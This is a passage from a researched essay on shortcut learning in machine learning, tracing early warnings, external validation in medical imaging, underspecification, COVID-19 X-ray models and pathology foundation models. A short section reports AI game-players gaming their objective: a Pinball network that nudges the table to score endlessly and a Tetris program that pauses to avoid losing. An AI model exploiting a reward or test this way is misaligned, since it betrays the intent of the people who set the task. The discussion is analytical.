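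Kim and colleagues have further evidence against this explanation. In medical journals, 6.2% of the studies included external validation, compared with 5.1% in other journals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Medical journals can publish work by engineers, so the journal is only a rough guide to what a study's authors had learned. But editors and reviewers at medical journals could have asked for external validation.

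Differences in vocabulary may have done more harm. In machine learning, "validation" means adjusting a model's settings on a separate part of the data before the final test, whereas in medicine it means confirming that a finished product works. A doctor who reads that a network performed well in validation may therefore wrongly think that the finished network has been tested. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, checked 201 papers on medical deep learning. Of these, 118 used the word only for adjustment, 74 only for testing, and nine for both. The proportions were almost the same in medical and non-medical journals, so readers could not infer the meaning from the type of journal. The researchers did not measure how many readers were misled.

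### "Beware of bias"

Some warnings were hard to act on because nobody had settled what the problem was. Bell and Wang found four different objections to spurious correlations in the machine-learning literature: that a cue is irrelevant to the task, that it won't generalise, that a person wouldn't use it, and that using it causes harm. They apply all four to Zech's X-ray networks. Someone who thinks the hospital's metal token is irrelevant might crop it out, which would have achieved very little. Someone worried about generalisation would test the network at another hospital, and someone worried about harm would want to know which patients it misdiagnoses. A developer who hears only that the data are "biased" could reasonably choose any of these.

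People who built datasets had even less guidance. *Fairness and machine learning* (2021), a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, observes that data collection for machine learning had not followed any established theoretical framework. Someone who gathered photographs from a search engine had no equivalent of the rules survey researchers use to draw a sample.

However, several warnings came with clear instructions. Dietterich's lesson was to randomise the order of collection, Kaufman's team told data miners to check when each input becomes available, and "test the model at another hospital" is also specific advice. Siontis's results count against vagueness as the explanation, because external validation already had a name and an accepted method in clinical prediction, yet most models still went without it.

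### Mistakes that cost little

A shortcut does no direct harm in a model that nobody uses. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025), a review of 458 competition tasks, begins by noting that few algorithms have reached clinical use. *Artificial intelligence in spine care* found that almost all the systems it reviewed remained research projects. When a model was not used on patients, nobody complained or sued, and there was usually no record of the mistakes it would have made.

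Testing every such model would also have been wasteful. When Siontis and colleagues published their figures, one letter to the journal was titled "External validation is only needed when prediction models are worth it". The reply argued for more rigorous validation.

This explanation may reverse cause and effect. *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models* attributes the small number of medical models in use mainly to their failure to generalise. If that is right, neglecting the problem did have consequences for developers, who spent years working on programs that hospitals could not use. Those wasted years were less visible than an injury to a patient would have been.

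The explanation also doesn't apply everywhere. Koch and colleagues point out that companies had increasingly been choosing algorithms for live products by their benchmark scores. Research on face recognition relied on a handful of datasets, many with significant racial and gender biases, while police forces were using the technology. Its mistakes could do serious harm, though mostly to people who had no say in how it was tested.

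### Practice that did change

Some researchers did act on the known risks. From about 2010, a growing number of vision researchers worked on domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model trained in one setting so that it works in another. In 2010, Kate Saenko and colleagues released a widely used image collection for this purpose, with pictures of the same kinds of office object from an online shop, a webcam and a good camera. In 2012, Khosla's team presented a method for reducing dataset bias.

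Most domain adaptation requires examples from the new setting, though these often don't need labels, so it mainly helps developers who already know where their model will be used. It also became a speciality with its own benchmarks, so a researcher could work on object recognition for years without using it.

The rebalanced dataset for visual question answering changed more people's habits because the organisers of that field's annual competition adopted it in 2017. In *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), Paullada and colleagues accept that repairs like this, in the form of specially built challenge sets, may remove some spurious cues, but argue that they do not address most other problems with the data and the research culture.

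In January 2015, an international group published the TRIPOD guideline, a 22-item checklist for papers on clinical models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Among other things, authors should state whether they developed a model, validated one or did both, and how the validation data differ from the development data. The guideline made a missing external test easier to spot, but it covers reporting, so a paper can comply by saying there was none. The 516 imaging studies appeared three years later, and in 2020 a version of TRIPOD for machine learning was still in preparation.

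### Was the neglect rational?

Defenders of the old habits can make a stronger argument than any of these excuses. Benchmarks worked. Models that scored better on them usually turned out to be better models, so a researcher who spent a month on external tests would probably have learned nothing useful. More formally, an extra test is worth running only if

$$p\,g>c,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the result changes a decision, $g$ is how much the better decision is worth, and $c$ is the cost of the test.

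For photographs, the defence is right about choosing between two networks. Models ranked almost the same on the new ImageNet pictures, so $p$ was tiny for that decision. But $p$ was much larger for deciding whether a network was accurate enough to use, because accuracy fell on the new pictures.

The defence also relies on results that nobody had until 2019. Before then, the best evidence available was the large losses in performance that Torralba and Efros had measured across datasets. Vision researchers who skipped external tests in 2012 were lucky that their rankings held up. They could not have known this in advance, and running the tests was one way to find out.

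Evidence from medicine gives the defence some support. Liu and colleagues pooled 14 studies that used outside data and compared networks with professionals on the same sample. The networks detected 87.0% of disease cases and the professionals 86.4%. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reports a pooled AUC of 0.93 for studies that tested on internal data and 0.90 for those using external data. The drop in AUC is modest, but sensitivity fell from 89% to 83%, so the networks would miss about 17 cancers in every 100 instead of 11.

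Both comparisons probably overstate the networks' performance. Liu's pooled figures are based on the most accurate result from each study. The cancer review compares different models in its two groups, and researchers may be more willing to test a model elsewhere if they expect it to pass. Kim and colleagues add that some researchers or sponsors might report only favourable results.

Other evidence suggests that small gains on medical benchmarks often did not reflect real improvement. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) examined eight competitions in which entrants could see their scores on one test set during the contest, while a second set decided the result. The paper compared the winner's lead over a model at the edge of the top 10% with how much a typical model's score changed between the two sets. In five competitions, the lead was smaller than this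 noise. In a sixth, on outlining collapsed lungs, scores dropped on the second set by more than the winner's lead, a sign of overfitting. Only two winners led by clearly more than the noise.

The gains in those competitions could disappear even without testing at a new hospital. But these gains were only the last refinements among the best entries, and larger advances may well have carried over. Varoquaux and Cheplygina also compiled 478 studies that used brain scans to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its early stages. Studies with more patients, which are closer to real conditions, tended to report lower accuracy, although results on large samples improved over the years.

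Zech's X-ray networks illustrate when the defence works and when it doesn't. The three networks trained on whole collections ranked in the same order on the combined test as in Indiana, so a developer choosing by held-out score would have picked the right one. For the five networks trained on groups with different pneumonia rates, the held-out ranking was the exact reverse of the Indiana ranking. The researchers had exaggerated some of those differences on purpose, each network had its own held-out patients, and the Indiana scores are imprecise. But a developer choosing among these five by held-out score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

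## Why the work of 2019 and 2020 felt like a discovery

While most developers still judged models by held-out scores alone, three papers made misleading cues a prominent research subject. Lapuschkin and colleagues described "Clever Hans predictors" in 2019 and offered a way to search for them. Geirhos and colleagues grouped such failures under the name "shortcut learning" in April 2020. That November, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues reported in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that networks with almost identical test scores can behave very differently on other data, and by then they could describe concern about shortcut learning as widespread.

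Most of the main claims in these papers had appeared in print before.

| Claim | Earliest known statement | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Models can pass held-out tests by using misleading cues | The Dreyfus brothers' tank story, 1992 | More cases, but no new principle |
| This differs from overfitting | Torralba and Efros, 2011, on dataset bias | A definition that sorts decision rules by the tests they pass |
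| Failures in different fields are one problem | Yudkowsky, 2008, who applied the tank story to all of AI | Documented cases from vision, language, games and hiring under one name |
| Highly praised systems have the problem too | Zech's team, 2018, on its copy of CheXNet | A network that outscored people at pinball |
| Explanations can reveal a model's habits across a dataset | Ribeiro's team, 2016, which selected a few representative explanations | A method that sorts every heatmap by similarity |
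| Equally accurate models can work differently | Breiman (2001), who retrained one small network 100 times | Tests on large networks, some of them built for real use |

### Sorting the heatmaps

Nobody can study a separate heatmap for each of several thousand pictures. Ribeiro's team had dealt with this by selecting a small, varied set of explanations for a person to check. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead grouped all the heatmaps with a method they called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It has four steps:

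1. Use layer-wise relevance propagation to make a heatmap for every picture of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape, so that a computer can compare them quickly.
3. Sort them into groups by spectral clustering.
4. Check how distinct the groups are, and show the distinct ones to a person.

Spectral clustering starts with a number $w_{ij}$ for each pair of heatmaps, which is large if the two are similar. In its simplest form, it then looks for ways to give each heatmap $i$ a value $v_i$ that keep this sum small:

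$$E(v)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

The sum is small when similar heatmaps have similar values. If the heatmaps form $k$ groups with no similarity between groups, each group can have its own value without adding to the sum. This gives $k$ independent ways to make the sum zero, so the matrix that defines $E$ has $k$ eigenvalues equal to zero, and the others are larger. Real groups overlap a little, so the first $k$ eigenvalues are only close to zero, but a large jump to the next one, called an eigengap, still suggests $k$ distinct groups.

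On the horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because shrinking pictures of different shapes to one shape puts the tag in different places. If so, the method would have trouble with a cue that moves from picture to picture, such as fur. A person still has to decide whether a hurdle is a fair clue to a horse.

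The aeroplane result is the best evidence that SpRAy could reveal a cue nobody was looking for. Large eigengaps in the deep network's aeroplane heatmaps led the team to the blue padding.

### Pinball without flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played the Atari game Pinball better than people do. As it trained, its heatmaps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer highlighted the flippers. The researchers then watched the games and found that the network moved the ball to a switch without touching the flippers. It then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch and scored indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have shut off play after a few hard nudges.

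Geirhos and colleagues cite an earlier program, from 2013, that also won in a way its makers would not have wanted, by pausing Tetris so that it would never lose. But the pinball network was one of a line of game-playing systems whose scores had led people to speculate about true machine intelligence. Many readers had taken such scores as evidence of skill, so the explanation was new to them even if the general warning was old.

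It is less clear that the network had learned a shortcut. Its task was to maximise its score, and Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that nudging was a rational way to do so. The strategy would fail only if someone changed the game's rules. The example is good evidence that a high score can mislead people about how a system works, but weaker evidence about spurious correlations.

### Fifty networks with the same score

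D'Amour and colleagues distinguished two reasons why a model might fail outside its training conditions. In the first, which they call structural failure, the misleading cue improves accuracy on the training distribution. For example, surgeons often draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous. Their judgment may depend on information the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model for such photographs has to use the ink. My earlier calculation with two cues is another example.

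The second reason is underspecification, which means that the training procedure could return many different models with about the same test score. The paper illustrates this with an epidemic. In a standard model, an infected person passes the disease to $\beta$ people a day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, the number of infected people therefore grows at a daily rate of

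$$\beta-\frac{1}{D}.$$

This rate is 0.2 both when $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ and when $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$. The early case counts are the same, but the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5%. A researcher who fits the model to the early counts could get either forecast, depending on where the fitting procedure starts.

To find out whether large networks have the same problem, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million pictures. They then tested all the copies on damaged versions of the ImageNet test pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average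 accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on damaged ones. This is consistent with the finding that models usually keep their ranking on new data. That finding compares networks of different designs, whose scores differ by many points, while these copies scored almost the same on ordinary pictures.

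The variation between copies is small compared with the failure they all shared. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet's score by 56 points, while the copies typically differed by two or three. Pixelation also damages the whole picture, so a network can do badly on it without relying on a misleading cue.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gives more direct evidence about shortcuts. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. A model that only checks whether the two sentences share the same words would get every such pair wrong. The copies' accuracy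 on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

These results showed a new limit on what anyone could have predicted. Even someone who knew the dataset, the network design and the misleading cue could not have said how strongly a particular trained copy of the network would rely on that cue, because that depended partly on the random seed.

The distinction between the two kinds of failure also matters to anyone repairing a model. In the two-cue example, giving up the shortcut lowers the standard test score by 15 points. When the problem is underspecification, a model without the shortcut may score just as well, so developers can look for one without giving up their benchmark results.

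### One name for many failures

Geirhos and colleagues conceded that shortcut learning was "not a novel phenomenon". They aimed to connect problems that parts of the machine-learning community had identified long before. Their paper opens by comparing the situation to physics before Newton's law of gravitation in 1687, when people thought that tides, planetary orbits and falling objects were largely unrelated. In The Gradient, three of them recalled that "seemingly disconnected failure cases" had been piling up while deep networks were celebrated for their successes.

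"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" brought together failures from fields whose researchers seldom read each other's papers. A hiring tool at Amazon preferred men even without applicants' names, because it could infer gender from details such as the names of women's colleges. BERT chose the right line of argument more often than chance by relying on the word "not". The paper also drew parallels from outside computing, including "surface learning", educational researchers' term for memorising enough to pass a multiple-choice exam.

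A shared name makes related work easier to find. A radiology researcher in 2018 would have needed to know the terms "dataset bias", "leakage", "annotation artefacts" and "horses" to find all the relevant warnings. When Bell and Wang later surveyed the literature, "shortcut" was one of their three search terms, though they had to discard papers about "shortcut connections", an unrelated feature of network design. It is hard to say how much of the new attention was due to the name, because D'Amour and colleagues cited other recent work on spurious correlations alongside work on shortcut learning, and the number of known failures was growing anyway.

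Putting many cases under one heading also made it easy to lose their details. The essay in The Gradient says that the pneumonia classifier "only looked at token types", meaning the metal markers on the X-rays. But the markers were only one of many cues to which hospital an X-ray came from, and the networks had probably used real signs of disease too. The simplified account fits the definition of a shortcut better than the actual result does.

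### What counts as a shortcut

The term "shortcut learning" arguably covers too much. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to agents that exploit a badly chosen reward, as the Tetris program did, and partly to adversarial examples. New photographs may remove the correlation between cows and grass, but they won't fix a reward that makes pausing the best move in Tetris.

The paper's standard for calling something a shortcut also shifts. It defines a shortcut as a rule that fails when conditions change, but one of its objections to texture is that people recognise objects by shape, though a rule based on fur could keep working in most photographs of cats. The researchers acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that in medicine we may want a model to do better than people.

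The four objections that Bell and Wang identified show the same shifting standards across the field. The table counts how many of 287 papers raised each one, and how many objected that a correlation was not causal. A paper could raise more than one objection.

| Objection | Papers |
|---|---|
| It does not generalise | 126 (44%) |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| It is harmful | 80 (28%) |
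| A person would not use it | 53 (18%) |
| It is not causal | 12 (4%) |

The most common objection to a correlation, that it fails when conditions change, is incomplete unless researchers say which changes a model should survive. No correlation holds under every condition, so without that information every correlation would count as spurious. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely provided it. Their example is an ImageNet photograph of a man holding a tench, a kind of fish, which is labeled only "tench". The man is a misleading cue if the task is to name the fish, even though he would be the main subject in a description of the picture.

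This makes old predictions harder to judge. A statistician who warned about non-causal correlations, a psychologist who warned about unintended cues and an engineer who warned about new conditions might all seem to have predicted shortcut learning, though their warnings would have covered overlapping but different things.

### Lost signals and premature discoveries

The repeated discovery of the same problem fits the sociologist Robert Merton's account of how science works. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963), he discussed "multiples", cases in which scientists make the same discovery independently, at about the same time or years apart. He argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people pay attention to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his stronger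 claim from 1961 that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation.

The work of 2019 and 2020 only partly fits the idea of independent discovery. By 2019 large networks were easy to obtain and retrain, and many researchers were looking for their weaknesses. McCoy's team and D'Amour's published very similar experiments within a year of each other, but D'Amour's team knew the earlier results and repeated some of them, so the two papers were not fully independent. The work of Geirhos and colleagues fits even less well, because they listed their predecessors.

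Merton's account of how discoveries get lost fits better. He wrote that a published finding can go unnoticed in the mass of other publications, and that its signal then "must be issued anew". Repeating the finding is redundant in that someone has already published it, but it may be the only way to make it common knowledge among scientists.

Breiman trained a small network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random initial weights, and got 32 different solutions of about equal accuracy. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) recalls first reading Breiman's paper as a doctoral student and returning to it from time to time, but realising only after finishing the 2020 project that it contained a small version of the same experiment. Like Dietterich, who knew the tank story before his insect classifier learned to use bubbles, D'Amour had come across the warning but did not connect it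 with the project.

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent offered a different explanation for neglected discoveries in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (Scientific American, 1972). He called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connected its implications to generally accepted knowledge. His main example was the 1944 finding by Oswald Avery and two colleagues that DNA carries hereditary information. The finding had little immediate influence on genetics. *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery* disputed even this example.

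Early warnings about shortcuts were not premature in Stent's sense. The accepted theory guaranteed a model's accuracy only on data from the same distribution as its training data, so it took one simple step to conclude that the model might fail on other data. The texture finding comes closest to being premature, because the early evidence for it conflicted with the usual belief that networks recognise shapes, but people could still understand what that evidence implied.

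According to UC Press' *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, Stent thought it appropriate for scientists to disregard premature claims. That does not excuse developers who ignored the warnings about dataset bias, because those warnings were not premature.

### Rediscovery or advance?

Those who call the work of 2019 and 2020 a rediscovery are right about the mechanism. Statisticians, vision researchers and Sturm had already described or measured it, and the three papers did not change the basic explanation.

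Merton's distinction between repeating an idea and extending it is a useful test for the opposite view. He complained that scholars had noticed multiple discoveries for more than a century without developing the idea, as if it were "condemned to repetition without extension". By that test, the research on random seeds is the best case for a real advance. Breiman had one small network and simple data, while the later teams measured how much large networks differed on tasks that people cared about. SpRAy also extended earlier work by exposing a cue that experts had overlooked.

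The unification is harder to assess. Newton's theory unified tides and orbits, and people could use it to calculate both. Geirhos and colleagues proposed that networks learn the easiest available solution, and that what is easy depends on the data and on how developers build and train the network. But they acknowledged that researchers poorly understood how architecture and training interact, and could make strong claims only about simple cases. Without an independent measure of ease, we can call a cue easy only after a network has learned it. The framework gave researchers a good list of things to investigate, but in 2020 developers could not use it to predict which shortcut a network would learn.

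## Whether shortcuts became rarer once the problem was famous

If models learned shortcuts mainly because developers did not know about the problem, such failures should have become rarer after 2020, when anyone could look them up under one name. The years since then are only a rough test of that explanation, because nobody keeps a register of trained models and their faults, and because the supply of data and publishing practices changed over the same period.

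### COVID-19 from two collections

In the spring of 2020, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported excellent scores. Because X-rays of the new disease were scarce, several groups took their COVID-19 images from GitHub-COVID, an online collection gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, and their other images from collections that had no COVID-19 cases. In Zech's data, pneumonia had been much more common at one hospital than at the other, but in these datasets the source of an image predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly. A model that recognised only the source could therefore score an AUC of nearly 1.

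In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model using 408 images from GitHub-COVID and the 112,120 NIH X-rays. They assembled a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 COVID-19 images from several hospitals and 96,270 other images from a single hospital. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

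The networks of DeGrave and colleagues had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the dataset they had trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. The first network lost about half of its advantage over chance, and the second lost 60%.

The researchers had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer misleading cues, because all the images came from one region. But the COVID-19 images and the others still came from separate collections. For example, 58.1% of the Spanish COVID-19 images were front-to-back views, compared with 4.7% of the others. Ranking every front-to-back image above the rest gives an AUC of

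$$0.5+\frac{0.581-0.047}{2}\approx 0.77.$$

In the first dataset, 26% of the GitHub images and 40% of the NIH images were front-to-back, so the same ranking would score about 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Even people who were looking for shortcuts and cited both Zech's work and Geirhos's underestimated a confounder they could have checked by counting.

To confirm that the networks used such cues, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-or-right markers between a COVID-19 image and a healthy one. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the healthy image, but fell only from nearly 100% to 99% for the COVID-19 image. This was one pair of images, but swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Simpler networks did no better on the other dataset. It also didn't help to count a Spanish image as positive only if a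 radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

The external scores may also be too high. The researchers found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the view at new hospitals as well, so a model could use either as a shortcut there.

These models test the effect of Zech's article, which had described the same danger in the same kind of image sixteen months before COVID-Net, one of the best known of them, appeared in March 2020. They are a poor test of the effect of Geirhos and colleagues' paper, because some of them came out before it, including COVID-Net, which preceded it by a month.

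### Twelve external tests in 61 papers

The problem was widespread. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers from January to early October 2020 on models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers and, after a full reading, judged 319 relevant. Only 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review, and none of those had produced a model fit for clinical use. The University of Cambridge, where many of the reviewers worked, reports 62 papers rather than 61 in its account of the published version, with the same conclusion.

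The reviewers judged 54 of the 61 papers to be at high risk of bias. In 13 papers, the COVID-19 patients differed markedly from the comparison group, which in some cases consisted of children. A network trained on data with children as the comparison group could do well by telling adults from children.

Thirteen papers reported an external test, but one team had unknowingly used a dataset that contained its own training data. That leaves twelve, or 20%. Even this figure may overstate how common external tests were in the field, because it covers only the best-documented papers. If none of the 258 papers that failed the quality check had run an external test, the share across all the papers would be about 4%.

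The harm to patients was probably small. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, though it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually relied on laboratory tests and hospitals feared liability.

### Pathology models that know the hospital

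Medical researchers later turned to foundation models, large models trained on broad data so that other developers can adapt them to their own tasks. Many of these analyze microscope slides of tissue. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so the slides carry traces of the hospital they came from, much as X-rays do.

*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025) measured that signature using 20 breast cancer slides from each of four hospitals. All the patients were white women aged 60 to 79, so differences in age, sex or race could explain little of the result. Zhang cut small patches from the slides and kept 4,029 that clearly showed one of two types of cancer. Eleven existing models turned the patches into features. For each model, Zhang trained one small classifier to identify the hospital from these features and another to identify the type of cancer.

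Zhang then added a small network, called an adaptor, that rewrites the features before the classifiers receive them. In essence, training adjusts the adaptor to reduce

$$L_{\text{cancer}}-\lambda L_{\text{hospital}},$$

where each $L$ measures the errors of one classifier and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The adaptor therefore helps the cancer classifier and hinders the hospital classifier, which meanwhile keeps trying to improve. The table gives AUCs for four of the models.

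| Model | Hospital, before | Hospital, after | Cancer type, before | Cancer type, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Virchow | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) give more precise figures for the UNI result, a fall from 0.948 to 0.579 for the hospital and from 0.982 to 0.961 for the cancer. They warn that a model can encode the hospital without relying on it, as the skin classifier in Brown and colleagues' study encoded age.

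That caution matters here because Zhang balanced the cancer types and hospitals when choosing slides. Knowing the hospital should therefore have helped little in identifying the cancer, as with Zech's balanced network. Zhang also tested only hospitals that were in the training data. The experiment is good evidence that an adaptor can hide much of the hospital's signature with little downside, but it does not show that the signature had caused mistakes or that hiding it would prevent them elsewhere. A different classifier might also recover some of what the adaptor seemed to remove.

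Other studies come closer to showing that models rely on shortcuts. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten public models it examined strongly represented the medical centre. Biological features outweighed features of the centre in only one model, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer for another, the confusion came specifically from images of other cancers taken at the same centre.

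Phuntsho and colleagues also describe an experiment by Carloni's team, who used slides digitised by several scanners. The tissue is identical in every scan of a slide, so any difference between predictions must come from the scanning. Training a model to give the scans similar features cut the variation in its predictions from 0.389 to 0.121, and its AUC for detecting a cancer mutation rose from 0.738 to 0.768. This result is much stronger evidence that a model relies on scanner differences than showing that a classifier can identify the hospital a slide came from.

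An adaptor like Zhang's could not have corrected the COVID-19 models. If all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, removing all information about the source also removes all information about the disease. Developers would have had to fix the data before training.

### Robots and recordings

Robotics researchers encountered the problem more recently, at least under its current name. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, write that shortcut learning "has received limited attention in robotics". They used 500 demonstrations of each simulated task, such as stacking blocks, to fine-tune models that control a robot arm, then placed three to five unrelated objects on the table.

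On four of the tasks, a model called π0.5 succeeded in 82 to 94% of attempts at the familiar table but 46 to 61% at the cluttered one. The researchers also trained a version whose attention had to match a map of the relevant objects. It succeeded in 73 to 88% of attempts at the cluttered table.

A robot that has learned no shortcut can still fail in a cluttered scene because its training included no clutter. Guiding the model's attention improved its performance, which makes it more likely that the model had been relying on irrelevant parts of the scene, but the experiment did not identify a particular cue it had used.

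The claim of limited attention is fair if it refers to the phrase "shortcut learning". Sun and colleagues cite two earlier robotics papers on shortcut learning, one about learning from video and one about the structure of robot datasets. But roboticists already knew the problem under another name. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described "causal confusion" in machines that learn by imitation. Their example was a self-driving car that learns to brake when the brake light on its dashboard comes on, because in the recordings the light was on whenever the human driver braked. Other roboticists had tried to make robots less fragile by varying their training data, without calling the problem a shortcut.

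The problem has a longer history in audio. By 2012, Sturm was exposing "horses", music systems that relied on irrelevant cues. Fourteen years later, Bolaños and colleagues were still developing ways to find such cues without guessing them first. Their system extracts the audio segments that most influenced a classifier, has several audio-language models describe them, and looks for recurring descriptions. It clearly named three of the four cues their classifiers had learned, including laughter as a cue for applause. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound".

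Warnings, both spoken and published, seem to spread slowly between fields, but the later fields did draw on earlier work. Sun's team and Bolaños's team both cite the work on images and borrowed methods from it.

### Did external validation become more common?

If the warnings changed practice, more researchers should be testing their models on outside data. No survey has applied the same criteria year after year, so the best available comparison is between reviews that covered different kinds of study.

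| What the review covered | Studies | With external validation |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from images, January to August 2018 | 516 | 6% |
| COVID-19 imaging models, January to October 2020 | 61 | 20% |
| Adapted medical foundation models, 2023 to August 2026 | 705 | 24.5% |

The rise from 6% to 24.5% is decent evidence of improvement, but only weak evidence of what caused it. The rise is too large to be chance, and the reviews' definitions do not explain it, because the later definition was stricter. Phuntsho and colleagues required a named independent source, while the 2018 survey counted some tests on later patients at the same hospital. But teams that work with foundation models may have more money and better access to data than the average team in 2018. Public medical datasets had also multiplied, which made external tests easier.

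Three quarters of the recent studies still had no confirmed external test. Only 10 of the 705 reported whether the model's stated confidence was reliable, and shortcuts can distort that too.

Reporting rules became stricter too. TRIPOD+AI, published in April 2024, updated the 2015 TRIPOD checklist to cover machine learning. Phuntsho and colleagues did not measure its effect, but their figures limit how large it can have been. Of their 705 studies, 549 date from 2025 or 2026, and at most 32% of those had external validation, even if they include all 173 studies that did. Like its predecessor, TRIPOD+AI governs only reporting. It is also meant for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, while nearly half of these studies involved outlining organs or tumours.

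### Failures that did not happen

The growing number of papers about shortcuts does not mean that shortcuts are becoming more common. The number of reported failures is roughly

$$\text{reports}=N\times q\times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of models, $q$ is the share that rely on a shortcut, and $s$ is the chance that somebody finds and publishes it. Suppose there are 1,000 models at first, 40% rely on a shortcut, and researchers expose 5% of those. That gives 20 reports. If there are later 5,000 models, 20% rely on a shortcut and researchers expose 20% of those, there will be 200 reports. Reports have increased tenfold although the problem has become half as common.

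The count is even less useful because it leaves out the shortcuts that teams prevented. A team that collects data on both healthy and sick patients from every hospital, or drops a suspicious dataset before training, has no failure to report. At most, it will mention the precaution in a sentence about its methods.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* offers rare evidence on whether shortcuts can be prevented. The researchers trained networks to detect particular differences between COVID-19 images and others, such as sharpness. They found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Four datasets are a small sample, and the search covered only certain cues. One of the three curated datasets, BIMCV, was also the source of DeGrave's Spanish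 COVID-19 images, which gave networks a shortcut once DeGrave's team combined them with images of healthy patients from another collection. Later users can therefore introduce shortcuts into carefully curated data by combining it with other data.

Searches that find nothing are also informative, but researchers seldom publish them alone. Ravuru and Srivastava reported one alongside their successful searches. Their method found no misleading cues that classifiers relied on to judge whether a review was positive or negative.

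Estimating $q$ would require choosing models without knowing whether they fail and testing them all in the same way. The studies of pathology models come closest, because each examined ten or more public models and found the hospital's signature in every one. This result shows how often models encode the hospital, but nobody has a comparable rate for how often they rely on it, either now or before 2020.

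### Knowledge or incentives?

Without that rate, we cannot say whether shortcuts became rarer. The evidence is better on what researchers did with the knowledge.

Researchers seem to have used their knowledge of shortcuts to find failures sooner. The source tag on horse photos went unreported for about eight years, while DeGrave's team published its results about six months after the first COVID-19 models. Speed also depended on how much attention a model received. CheXNet drew a lot of attention in 2017, and Oakden-Rayner criticised the data behind it within five weeks.

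Prevention still lagged behind in 2020, partly because of ignorance. The team that tested its model on its own training data evidently did not know what the dataset contained, and many of those who rushed to help in the pandemic may never have read a radiology paper. The cleaner datasets from medical professionals suggest that knowledge helps, although these professionals, unlike outsiders, also had access to sick and healthy patients at the same hospitals.

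Incentives also contributed. Janizek told Physics World that the literature focused heavily on "the nicest, most interesting new architecture", although his team found that the choice of architecture made little difference and better data made a large one. One group can develop a new architecture in a few weeks and publish a paper on it, whereas better data would have required several hospitals to collect images of both kinds of patient during an emergency.

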